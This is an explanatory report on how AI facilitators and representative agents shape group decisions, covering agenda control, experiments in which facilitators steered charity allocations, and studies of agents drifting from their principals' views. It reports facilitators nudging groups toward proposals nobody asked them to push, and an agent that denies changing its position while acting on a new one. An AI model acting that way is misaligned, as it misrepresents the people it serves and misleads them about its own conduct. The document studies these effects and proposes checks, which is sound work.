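Three residents, Ana, Ben and Cara, start with one proposal and vote on each new one in turn. Ana and Ben vote to replace the first proposal with the second. Ben and Cara then vote to replace the second with the third, and Ana and Cara vote to replace the third with the fourth. A majority supports each change, but all three residents like the fourth proposal less than the first.

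Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that such journeys are harder than McKelvey's theorem suggests. They use a circle called the yolk to mark the centre of the group's opinion. It is the smallest circle that meets every line with at least half of the voters' ideals on each side, counting ideals on the line towards both sides. A single majority vote can move the result away from the middle of the yolk by at most the circle's diameter, which is about £5,900 in the example. A facilitator would therefore need a series of votes on increasingly strange proposals to reach an extreme result. Feld and colleagues also find that agendas move a group towards the centre much more easily than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end there.

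Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to vote on which aircraft to own. They designed a sequence of questions to lead to the fleet they preferred, and the club chose it. They reported this in 1977 along with laboratory experiments, in which committees given different agendas tended to reach the decisions those agendas were designed to produce. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that under some circumstances a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but that nobody yet knew how wide the range of those circumstances was.

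Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed a further experiment to make discussion and interaction easier, and the agenda remained a predominant factor in what the groups chose. Discussion might be expected to break this control because members can compare notes and propose something else.

### Looking ahead, changing the rules and talking it over

The working group's residents voted naively, each choosing the option she or he liked better in every round. Suppose instead that they know one another's rankings and look ahead. When the facilitator puts parks against roads, Ana can see that if parks win, the library will beat them in the next round, and the library is her last choice. She therefore votes for roads. Roads win the round and then beat the library. The facilitator's plan has failed, although a facilitator that expects this can choose a different order:

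| First vote | Option that enters last | Winner if residents vote naively | Winner if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks against roads | Library | Library | Roads |
| Roads against library | Parks | Parks | Library |
| Library against parks | Roads | Roads | Parks |

The facilitator can still get any result, but it has to predict how people will vote. An AI facilitator may be able to predict this better than the residents can, because it may have read everything they have said or written, while each resident remembers only part of it.

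Procedural rules offer a second defence. Kenneth Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) considers groups that vote on one issue at a time. If Ana, Ben and Cara vote first on roads and then on parks, the middle of their three preferred amounts wins each vote, and they settle on £15,000 for roads and £10,000 for parks. No series of proposals can lead them far from those amounts, because they may change only one amount at a time and a majority opposes every change.

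This takes power from whoever orders the votes, but gives some to whoever defines the dimensions. Suppose the same residents vote first on the total and then on the difference between the two amounts. The middle ideal for the total is £30,000, and the middle ideal for the difference is zero, so each project gets £15,000. Dividing the question this way gives the parks £5,000 more.

A third reply is that deliberation makes circles rarer. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each person likes options less the farther they are from that person's favourite in either direction. If the working group's options are arranged as parks, roads, library, Ana's and Ben's rankings fit the line, but Cara's does not, because she ranks roads, the middle option, last. If discussion persuades her to prefer roads to parks, all three rankings fit. Roads then beat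 both other options by 2 to 1, whatever the order of votes.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) tested this with data from Fishkin's deliberative polls. It found that participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked after deliberation than before. The shift was larger on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The study also found that this shift was not merely a side effect of people coming to agree on the answer.

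This is good evidence against the idea that circles make majority decisions meaningless, but weaker evidence that an agenda-setter's power is limited. People whose rankings fit a single line have come to judge the options by one main consideration, and someone may have suggested that consideration to them. If the facilitator presents the panel's budget as a choice between safety and leisure, the order of votes may stop mattering because the framing has already determined which project is in the middle. The AI agents in Hong and Yoon's sessions preferred either/or questions, which could have the same effect because two alternatives suggest a line with two ends.

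### The charity-allocation experiments

Theories of voting describe what an agenda-setter could do on purpose. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how AI facilitators affected groups' decisions when the facilitators were instructed only to help the group agree.

Participants met by text chat in groups of three. In each of three rounds, they saw three new charities, individually divided a budget among them, discussed the split for up to five minutes, and then divided the budget again. Parisi and colleagues gave away $7,200 in real money based on the final splits, and groups that agreed more closely had more say over where it went.

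The first study, with 204 people, compared three models given only a short instruction to help the group reach an exact split. The second, with 675, compared no facilitator with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion and was instructed not to suggest any amounts. The other looked for specific problems, such as a quiet member or a hasty agreement, and responded with a question or prompt. It was instructed not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas.

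Neither the summariser nor the problem-spotter significantly improved consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose during discussion by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement.

But some of the decisions were different. Groups with the problem-spotter gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than groups without a facilitator did, and groups with the summariser gave it 3.8 points less. In the first study, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than unfacilitated groups did. Measuring only how well the groups agreed would not have revealed these differences.

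Parisi and colleagues call the steering analysis exploratory because they chose their sample size to detect changes in consensus. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 chances to find a difference by accident. The reported p-value for the women's fund was below 0.001, which is low enough to survive a standard correction for 18 comparisons. Two other features of the analysis leave more doubt. It compared final allocations without subtracting what people had wanted before the discussion. The evidence is also weaker than it looks if the test counted the three members of each group separately, because people who have just agreed on a split are not independent observations.

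The mechanism is even less certain. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators repeat and formalise unusual proposals, so that a number one person mentions in passing becomes "the proposed split" and the others adjust to it. In one transcript, a participant wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but added that they could "definitely change". The facilitator repeated both splits, and within seconds the first participant offered to go up to 50% as well. The facilitator then proposed the more extreme split to the group and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, but nobody did.

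Another facilitator, GPT-5 mini, went further and opened one discussion with three ready-made splits, which it named Option A, B and C. It had no instruction against suggesting amounts. The next participant to state a preference wrote only "option b".

Repeating unusual proposals would explain why allocations tended to shift most for the charities where unfacilitated groups varied most. It does not explain why both facilitators lowered the allocation to the women's fund, since unusual proposals can be high as well as low. The larger shift also came from the problem-spotter, although Parisi and colleagues noticed the repetition particularly in the summariser. Some tendency of the model may also have contributed, but the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

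People also steer one another without a facilitator. In one unfacilitated group, a participant proposed 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other two accepted these figures within a minute. An AI facilitator differs partly in how much it writes. The summariser wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, compared with 128 from the three humans together. GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words, and the people in its groups wrote about 100.

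Participants liked having a facilitator, and many of those who preferred one wrote that it had made the discussion more inclusive, whereas those who preferred none did not mention inclusion. Yet participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.2 without one, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the problem-spotter, and members sent slightly fewer messages overall when a facilitator was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That name is a little too strong, because the impression of inclusion appeared in the reasons people gave for their preference but not in their ratings of how far they had felt heard, which averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version.

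The shift in the panel could be smaller or larger than this. The charity groups earned influence by agreeing, whatever they agreed on, so they had a reason to accept any clear number on the screen. Residents who have to live with the result have more reason to resist, but they would also see the facilitator's text for far longer than five minutes.

### More information, but the same decisions

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested facilitators on a task where some answers were better than others. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five decision-makers who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and each member saw only some of them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because only someone with all the facts can tell which option is best.

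With one point added for each favourable fact and one subtracted for each unfavourable fact, the city of Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But Alsobay and colleagues distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to every member. On the facts each member saw, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. A group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew.

Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, and others had either a sixth participant or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were not professionals. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons, but neither knew anything about the cities.

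| | No facilitator | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose facts, added up, favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with a GPT-4o facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one. A likely reason is that GPT-4o called on people by name more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants found being called on by name helpful, and others felt singled out.

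The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last row could be due to chance, and in every condition far fewer groups chose Eldoron than the facts they mentioned would justify. Alsobay and colleagues found that a group's choice depended more on what its members said about Myloria than on what they said about the other cities. They suggest that members' first impressions influenced how they used everything they heard later.

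This result does not rule out that AI facilitators influence decisions. With about 70 groups in each condition, a rough 95% interval for GPT-4o's effect runs from 23 percentage points fewer correct choices to 6 points more. The task could also hide small shifts, because a group either chooses Myloria or does not, whereas a charity's share can move by five points. A slight influence rarely changes a choice that every member already favours. The panel makes both kinds of decision, since it divides money between projects and also decides whether to build the crossing.

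Together, the two experiments suggest that a facilitator's effect on how a discussion runs does not reliably predict its effect on what the group decides. In the hidden-profile task, GPT-4o got more members to contribute and more facts shared, but the outcome did not detectably change. In the charity task, agreement and participation barely changed, but groups gave some of the money to different charities.

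### When each meeting starts from the last summary

Neither experiment followed a group from one meeting to the next. The charity groups completed three rounds in under an hour, but each round had new charities, so a shift in one round could not carry over to the next. What follows is therefore inference.

Suppose that each month the facilitator's summary moves the youth club's share of the budget 1 percentage point below what the residents would otherwise have chosen, and that the next meeting starts from that summary. Suppose also that at each meeting the residents undo some fraction k of the gap they have inherited. If d is the monthly shift, the gap after n meetings is

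$$x_n = d\,\frac{1-(1-k)^n}{k}$$

If the residents undo half of the gap at each meeting, it levels off at 2 points. If they undo a quarter, it reaches 3.9 points after twelve meetings and never exceeds 4. If they undo nothing, it grows by 1 point per meeting and reaches 12 points after a year. So whether small shifts add up depends much more on how well the residents correct them than on how long the panel meets.

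The gap would reach 12 points after a year only if the shifts also pointed the same way. If their direction varied at random and nobody corrected them, the typical gap would be about 3.5 points. Parisi and colleagues found shifts in both directions across different charities, which would partly cancel out in a panel whose topics kept changing. But a panel that returns to the same youth club every month, with the same model writing the summary, could be pushed in a similar way each time.

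The residents will probably correct some distortions, because they remember parts of the discussion, they talk between meetings, and the club's supporters will notice if its share keeps falling. Complete omissions are harder to correct because readers see nothing to dispute. Suppose a minor proposal has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, and nobody revives it once it has been dropped. After the eleven summaries that link twelve meetings, it has about a 31% chance of still being under discussion. It could disappear without anyone arguing against it or any single summary looking unfair.

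Researchers could measure the correction rate directly by giving groups with similar views different summaries of the same first meeting, one of them slightly biased, and then letting the groups hold several more meetings without interference. If the groups' decisions moved back together, the residents would be correcting the bias. If the gap between their decisions persisted or widened, even a small bias in a facilitator would matter to a group that met all year.

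## Drift: changes in an agent's position that no argument explains

Drift is a change in an agent's stated position that neither a new reason nor a new instruction from its principal explains. For example, in January the shift worker tells her representative agent that she wants the panel to fund the youth club. In June the agent ranks the crossing first, although she has told it nothing new. This is drift unless another resident gave the agent a good argument in the meantime, in which case deliberation may be working as it should.

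### Telling drift from a change of mind

To distinguish drift from legitimate revision, it helps to ask whether the agent encountered a new reason, whether anyone can trace the change to that reason, and whether the principal would endorse the change.

A reason is new only if the agent lacked it when it took its earlier position, so hearing the same point again does not count. To trace the change to a new reason, the panel would have to delete that reason from the agent's context, run the agent again and see whether it returns to its old position. Asking the agent to explain itself is not enough, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any position. Only the shift worker can say whether she endorses the change, and she should see the reason before she answers.

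The three answers can conflict. For example, the agent may stop supporting the club when the cost of its new roof comes up in May. With the roof report deleted, the agent supports the club again, so a new reason explains the change and this is not drift. But the shift worker would have kept supporting the club at that price, because her son has nowhere else to go in the evening. The agent has misjudged her priorities, and she can prevent a repeat by narrowing its mandate.

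Suppose nobody offers a new argument after March, but the agent keeps reading minutes about cars and injured children, and by June it prefers the crossing. When the shift worker finds out, she says she has come to prefer the crossing too. The agent now represents her correctly, but only by luck, because it would have changed its position whether or not she had changed hers. The change is therefore still drift, even though she endorses it.

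### Five ways a position can move

Several processes can produce the same change in June, and each calls for a different check.

| Source of the change | What happens on the panel | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the model prior | The agent's notes barely mention the club, so it falls back on the model's usual answer | Ask the same model without her notes |
| Accumulated context | Six months of minutes about road accidents fill the agent's input | Run the agent again without the minutes |
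| Pull toward agreement | Most of the others favour the crossing, and the agent joins them | Keep their reasons but hide how many hold each view |
| Rewritten memory | Software condenses "wants the club" to "wants affordable projects" | Compare the notes with the original interview |
| Random variation | The agent gives a different answer to the same question | Ask several times without changing anything |

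Random variation is easy to mistake for the other kinds of drift. If an agent picks the club 80% of the time and the crossing 20% of the time, asking it once in January and once in June will produce different answers in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if nothing has changed.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a model's position as a probability distribution over its answers to a question. A shift in stated belief is a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y is an answer, c is the text the model has accumulated, and ∅ means that no text has accumulated. Shifts in behaviour are defined the same way, with actions in place of answers.

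### Debates in which no agent could hear another

Taubenfeld and colleagues found in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) that language models playing partisan debaters drifted toward the underlying model's stance, whatever their persona. But a debater may also change position in response to its opponents. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used the same debate procedure and added controls that separate the two explanations.

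They took 640 profiles of fictional Korean citizens and had a language model answer eight policy questions as each of them, choosing between two positions every time. They then ran debates, with six different models in turn:

1. A room seats six agents, three from each side. Nothing in the debate tells an agent which answer it gave in the survey.
2. In each of three rounds, every agent reads the transcript so far and speaks once.
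3. After each round, every agent answers the survey question again in private, with the transcript in its context.

In one control, the re-ask, the same agents answered the survey again without any discussion, which measures random variation. In the other, the sealed monologue, they went through the same steps as in the debate but saw only their own earlier turns, which adds the effect of writing arguments. The debate adds the effect of other agents.

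Agents changed sides in 41–50% of debate seats, depending on the model, and in 39–44% of monologue seats. The rooms began evenly split, so a 50% rate usually meant that all three agents on one side had switched. Re-asking changed 5–30% of answers but left the rooms close to an even split, so random variation explains only a small part of the movement.

The table shows results for GPT-6-sol, the study's main model. Each figure is the percentage choosing the position named on the left. Every debate and monologue room began at 50%.

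| Position | Model with no persona | Personas in the first survey | After debate | After monologue | Korean public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation before renewables | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 70 |
| Renewable technology before recycling | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 | 51 |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 56 |

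The debates and monologues ended in nearly the same positions, which differed from those of the Korean public. They sometimes differed from the model prior too. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost never put adaptation before renewables, yet nearly every agent did so by the end. The agents moved toward the answer that the model gives for most of its personas. The shift worker would find this kind of drift hard to spot. Her agent might move toward the position that the model typically gives a resident with her job and family, and that position would still sound like hers.

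Other agents did have some influence. In GPT-6-sol's rooms, the final counts in debate and monologue differed by 0.32 agents more than those in two runs of the same monologue. This excess was 1.2 agents on the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas had been divided. On most other questions, the monologues already ended close to unanimity, so other agents could add little further movement. The experiment therefore shows that agents can drift without other agents present, but it is weaker evidence that other agents have no effect.

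The choice of agents may also have inflated the movement. Only 11% of personas had put tax benefits first, but they made up half the agents in those rooms. An answer this unusual for a model may be easy to change, and writing a few sentences on the subject may have been enough to change it.

### One line that holds an agent in place

Jang and colleagues then added one line to each agent's prompt in the first round, telling it which side it supported. Among agents that had chosen their own side in the survey, movement fell from 40–49% to 0–15%, depending on the model. When the researchers assigned sides to reflect public opinion, movement fell from 48–50% to 1–27%.

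The line appeared only once, but a further run with GPT-6-sol suggests that its effect lasted into later rounds because agents could read what they had already argued. Agents in this run opened by arguing for their assigned side, and none of them later left it. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns from the survey, 47% moved. Hiding the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference. Jang and colleagues cannot tell whether agents keep their position because they tend to be consistent, because they persuade themselves, or because the model treats the line as an instruction.

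Two other models rated the debate transcripts for justification, respect and replying to others. Rooms in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high as rooms in which 47% of agents did. The budget panel would therefore learn little about drift by checking whether the discussion in its minutes looks thoughtful.

### The Shin-Kori test

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues used records from the poll's first survey to build 498 agents for each model, giving each agent a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

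| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 |

The six models began as far apart as 29% and 89%, but all ended with a majority for halting, while the real panel favoured resuming. The sealed monologues also ended with majorities for halting, within 9 points of the debates. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming, so they were not simply reciting history.

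The real panel changed more than its steady percentages show. About 36% of its members were undecided at the start and only 3% at the end. Individuals may also have switched sides in both directions, but the organisers did not release the later individual records needed to check this. The agents' deliberation was also much less thorough than the real panel's, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. The mismatch is good evidence against using such agents to predict public opinion. It is weaker evidence of how a real representative agent would behave with a detailed record of one person's views.

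Another part of the test is more relevant to a representative's memory. Each agent read an argument against its own position, and Jang and colleagues varied only the label giving its source. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the label named another participant, 34% when it named an expert, and 75% when there was no label. When the label falsely presented the argument as the agent's own last turn, 93% switched. With this false label, more than 80% of agents switched in each of the six models.

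If software rewrites the shift worker's notes between meetings and gets her view wrong, her agent will probably follow the notes. It may do so even when a resident remembers what she said. This is an inference from a single survey answer, since Jang and colleagues did not test notes that software condenses over months. But it suggests that the notes should keep her own words separate from the agent's later paraphrases.

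### What an agent has been reading

An agent's position can also shift because of text that nobody meant as persuasion. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng summarises experiments from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. After Grok-4 had 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy in its context, its stance on political questions changed more than a quarter of the time, although its parameters stayed the same. Models shifted toward the political leaning of the texts, whether conservative or progressive, and more capable models often shifted further.

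A reader who changes position after 80,000 words of political philosophy has not necessarily drifted, since the books contain reasons. But a model whose position depends on which collection it reads is hard to describe as weighing those reasons. Tracing the change to a particular argument would help show whether the model drifted, as would checking whether a model that reads both collections reaches the same position in either order.

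Geng also reports that what a model does can differ from what it says. After a long context, an agent may deny that its position has changed but allocate resources differently. It would be safer for the shift worker to check her agent's rankings than to ask it every month whether it still supports the club, because it could say yes even though it has started to rank the club third.

### The pull toward agreement

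Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 100 agents in a network and had them debate the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Half the agents began by strongly agreeing that it does, and half by strongly disagreeing. In each of 100 iterations, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour and could accept, reject or ignore it. Accepting moved the agent one step toward the neighbour on a seven-point scale, and rejecting moved it one step away.

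With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the population moved to the agreeing side, mostly within 20 iterations when agents often met opponents. If agents were only compromising, they should have gathered in the middle. The shift happened even when only 30% of agents started on the agreeing side, provided that the network mixed the two groups well. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, barely moved until Cau and colleagues told agents their neighbours' opinions.

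Llama's movement looks like a bias toward saying yes, but it could be a preference for the view that the ship is the same. These runs used only the positive statement, and an earlier study by the same group found that the effect of a negative statement depended heavily on the model. The panel could guard against a bias toward yes by asking its agents both whether to fund the crossing and whether to leave it unfunded.

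Agents can change position even when no other agent in the conversation starts with an opposing view. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study in which Erica Coppolillo, Giuseppe Manco and Luca Maria Aiello gave every agent in a conversation the same view on a divisive topic. The agents moved away from that view, often toward liberal positions. A pull toward the others' opening position can't explain this shift, because they all started with the same one. Tests that questioned the models one at a time did not detect the bias.

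The direction is not always liberal. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated more than 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents exchanging messages for eight rounds. On political statements, groups drifted to the right with three of the four models. El and colleagues labelled each connection between two agents as friendly or unfriendly, and fitted a formula for an agent's next position:

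$$P(\text{agent } i \text{ takes side } +1)=\sigma\big(a\,F_i+b\,U_i+g_i\big)$$

F and U are the sums of the current positions of the agent's friendly and unfriendly contacts, with one side counted as +1 and the other as −1. The term g is the agent's own leaning on the question, and σ converts the total into a probability. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the fitted values are a = 3.00 and b = −0.47, so friendly contacts attracted an agent far more than unfriendly ones repelled it. For Llama-3.1-8B, they are a = 2.34 and b = 0.32. Because b is positive, those agents moved slightly toward even the contacts labeled unfriendly in their instructions.

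This seems to contradict the sealed monologues, because with three of the four models, the formula predicted little better than chance when it left out the contacts. The difference is probably due to what the agents could read. El and colleagues gave each agent only the latest messages from others and no record of its own earlier turns. In Jang and colleagues' study, that record kept agents' positions stable. Without its own earlier arguments, an agent has little besides its persona to weigh against its neighbours' messages.

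### Committed agents that gave way

To measure drift in agents with strong views, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten agents firm positions on subsidies for electric cars, five on each side. One was a climate scientist who considered the subsidies a moral necessity. The agents answered a six-item questionnaire in each of 20 rounds, with or without discussion, and could see their own past answers. The average change is on a scale from −1 to +1.

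| Model | Stayed on their side: alone / in discussion | Average change: alone / in discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% / 100% | 0.11 / 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% / 97% | 0.08 / 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 90% | 0.16 / 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% / 60% | 0.26 / 0.51 |

Here, agents that kept their position when alone sometimes abandoned it in discussion. With less committed personas, some models' agents changed position considerably even without discussion. Claude Opus 5's agents converged, while GPT-4.1's spread further apart. A clear statement of the principal's view therefore seems to prevent an agent from drifting when it is alone, but how well the agent keeps its position in discussion depends on the model.

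Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call any loss of the assigned stance in discussion "alignment drift". This is broader than drift as defined here because it includes agents persuaded by a good argument, as some of Claude Opus 5's agents may have been. The agents that had no discussion also wrote no statements, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of hearing others from the effect of writing one's own case. Having agents with the same personas write statements without seeing anyone else's would have separated the two.

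These experiments suggest that an agent may drift to a stable position and stay there instead of moving further every month. Llama's agents made most of their move early in the well-mixed networks, and El and colleagues' groups typically settled before the eighth round. The broad differences between models also remained when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues doubled both the number of agents and the number of rounds. If agents do settle this way, comparing an agent's June position with its May position would miss the change, so the panel should compare June with January.

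But a month on the budget panel would differ from a round in a simulation, because the agents would receive new minutes, rewritten notes and perhaps a new underlying model. Any of these could change where their positions settle. El and colleagues propose applying their analysis to Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post. This could show how positions change outside a laboratory.

### Keeping an account of every change

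*Belief Engine*, a system that Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, describe, takes the agent's position out of the language model's hands. A separate program calculates the position, and the model only puts it into words. Each time a message arrives, the program does the following:

1. It extracts the claims in the message and marks each as for or against the proposition under discussion.
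2. It gives each claim a strength between 0 and 1. If a claim closely resembles one already in memory on the same side, only the stronger of the two counts.
3. It recalculates the agent's stance from all the claims that count.
4. It tells the language model what the stance is, supplies the strongest stored claims from both sides, and has the model write a reply.

The calculation in the third step is

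$$L=\sum_i p_i\ln(1+s_i\gamma_i),\qquad S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1$$

where p is +1 for a claim in favour and −1 for a claim against, and s is its strength. The weight γ equals a, called anchoring, for the claims the agent starts with, and u, called uptake, for claims it meets later. The stance S runs from −1, full opposition, to +1, full support.

Suppose anchoring is 1 and the shift worker's agent starts with two claims in favour of the youth club, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. Its stance is 0.48. In May it learns of a claim against the club, about the roof, with a strength of 0.9. With uptake at 1 the stance falls to 0.21, and with uptake at 0.2 it falls only to 0.42. If three more residents repeat the point about the roof in similar words and no more strongly, the stance does not change. The shift worker can see in the record that the claim about the roof accounts for the whole change, and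 decide whether she agrees.

This makes the second drift test, tracing the change, almost automatic. It also limits several sources of drift, since long minutes or the number of opposing agents can change the stance only if they introduce claims the program counts as new. In Yang and colleagues' check, the model's wording followed the calculated stance closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between the assigned stance and the stance another model inferred from the text.

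The guarantee covers only the calculation. A language model still extracts the claims and can misread them. One way of setting the strengths uses a program trained on people's ratings of argument quality, which don't measure truth. The stance is also a single number for a single proposition, so it cannot record that the shift worker likes the club but distrusts the builder who would repair it.

Yang and colleagues also replayed 2,495 records of people in real online discussions to see how well the formula reproduced their changes of opinion. It worked best for people who had moved in the direction of the arguments they received. The improvement across all participants was modest, because many did not move, or moved for reasons that the program's extracted arguments did not capture. Some of those reasons may have been good. Still, requiring an agent to always pass the tests for drift would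 hold it to a standard that people often fail to meet.

### The opposite fault

The remedies for drift make agents less likely to change position, and they can go too far. In the rooms where GPT-6-sol's agents had chosen their own side and then had it restated, none of them changed sides over three rounds, whatever the others said. Each position had three supporters at the start and the same three at the end. Discussion in such a group amounts to a vote, since no reason could have changed the result.

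The Shin-Kori agents show the same fault more clearly. Jang and colleagues told agents how their real respondents had answered the first survey, and that answer often conflicted with the position the agent had taken after reading the summaries. When it did, between 88% and 100% of agents, depending on the model, ended up with the respondent's answer. Perhaps a delegate should do this, but the respondents answered before they received any information, and some might have changed their minds.

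An agent that never changes its position also loses the benefits of discussion on questions that have a right answer. On mathematics problems, El and colleagues found that groups starting with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than groups starting with a right majority switched to a wrong one. If the panel's agents are working out how much the roof will cost, they ought to be easy to correct. A separate worry is that an agent that never moves can also affect the people around it.

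How much an agent should change its position therefore depends on whether it is stating a wish or a factual belief. The shift worker wants her son to have somewhere safe to spend the evening. Only she can change that wish, so her agent should restate it at every meeting. Her belief that the club is cheap to run is factual, and her agent should give it up if someone shows that the bills are high. When a wish and a factual claim conflict, as they do over the roof, the agent can report the argument to her and keep its position until she replies. This takes some of her time, and if the panel has to vote before she finishes work, the agent has to vote on her old instructions.

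A provider could test for both faults together. In January, it could ask the shift worker what would change her mind about the club, and she might say a repair bill above £40,000. It would then show one copy of her agent a credible bill for £50,000, and another copy fifty pages of minutes that praise the crossing but contain no new arguments. The first copy should change its position or ask her what to do, and the second should do neither. Both tests are needed because an agent that ignores everything would pass the one with the minutes, and an agent that follows whatever it read last would pass the one with the bill.

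## Influence through numbers and persistence

The shift worker's agent keeps asking for the youth club until she changes her mind. Its position does not drift, but this gives the other residents a fixed position to adjust to, month after month. An agent can move a group this way without running the discussion, having a better argument or trying to persuade anyone. Several agents can move the group further if they take the same position, as agents that run on the same language model often do.

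### Averaging with a member who never moves

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how a group comes to agree. At each meeting, every member replaces her opinion with a weighted average of all the members' current opinions, including her own. Suppose the residents all want to spend £10,000 on the youth club, and one agent asks for £20,000 every month. Each resident gives the agent 5% of the weight and divides the other 95% among the residents. If x is the residents' opinion after t meetings and a is the agent's, then

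$$x_{t+1}=0.95\,x_t+0.05\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a-x_t=0.95^{\,t}\,(a-x_0)$$

The gap shrinks by 5% at each meeting. After 12 meetings 54% of it remains, and the residents want to spend about £14,600. After 24 meetings 29% remains, and they want to spend about £17,100. If they kept meeting, the amount would get arbitrarily close to £20,000.

A smaller weight would only delay this. Even at 1%, the residents would end up at £20,000, because only they adjust. If the agent also adjusted, giving the residents' opinion a weight v while they gave its opinion a weight w, the residents would cover w/(w + v) of the gap before the two sides met. If both weights were 5%, they would meet halfway. If the agent gave the residents 45% and they still gave it 5%, they would cover only a tenth of the gap. So the result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent never changes. A resident who never changed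 her position would also limit the agent's effect. If she always insisted on £10,000 and the others gave her 5% as well, they would settle at £15,000.

More agents have more influence because each adds weight. If three agents ask for the same sum and each has 5% of the weight in the group's decision, the gap between the group's figure and theirs shrinks by 15% at each monthly meeting, and 14% of it remains after a year.

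### Members who remember their first opinion

Most people don't forget what they wanted in January. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model in 1990 in which members hold partly to their first opinions. If λ is a member's openness to influence, the residents' opinion becomes

$$x_{t+1}=\lambda\,(0.95\,x_t+0.05\,a)+(1-\lambda)\,x_0$$

Let s be the share of the original gap that the residents have covered. With openness at 90%, the formula simplifies to

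$$s_{t+1}=0.855\,s_t+0.045,\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad s=\frac{0.045}{1-0.855}\approx 0.31$$

The residents settle at about £13,100, moving most of the way there in the first year. The table shows where they settle for other values.

| Openness | One agent with 5% weight | Three agents with 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% of the gap | 100% |
| 99% | 83% | 94% |
| 90% | 31% | 57% |
| 50% | 5% | 13% |

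Attachment to the first opinion is the assumption that matters most here. Giving that opinion a weight of only 10% prevents more than two-thirds of the eventual shift towards a single agent.

But the model also assumes that this first opinion never fades. Suppose that each January the residents take their current view as the new starting point, perhaps because last year's minutes record it. They cover 26% of the gap in the first year and 46% by the end of the second, compared with 30% by then if they had kept the original starting point. If they keep resetting this way each year, there is eventually no limit on how much of the gap they cover.

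The residents might also learn to discount an agent that says the same thing every month. In DeGroot's model, if they halved the agent's weight after each meeting, they would never move more than about 10% of the way from their original view to the agent's.

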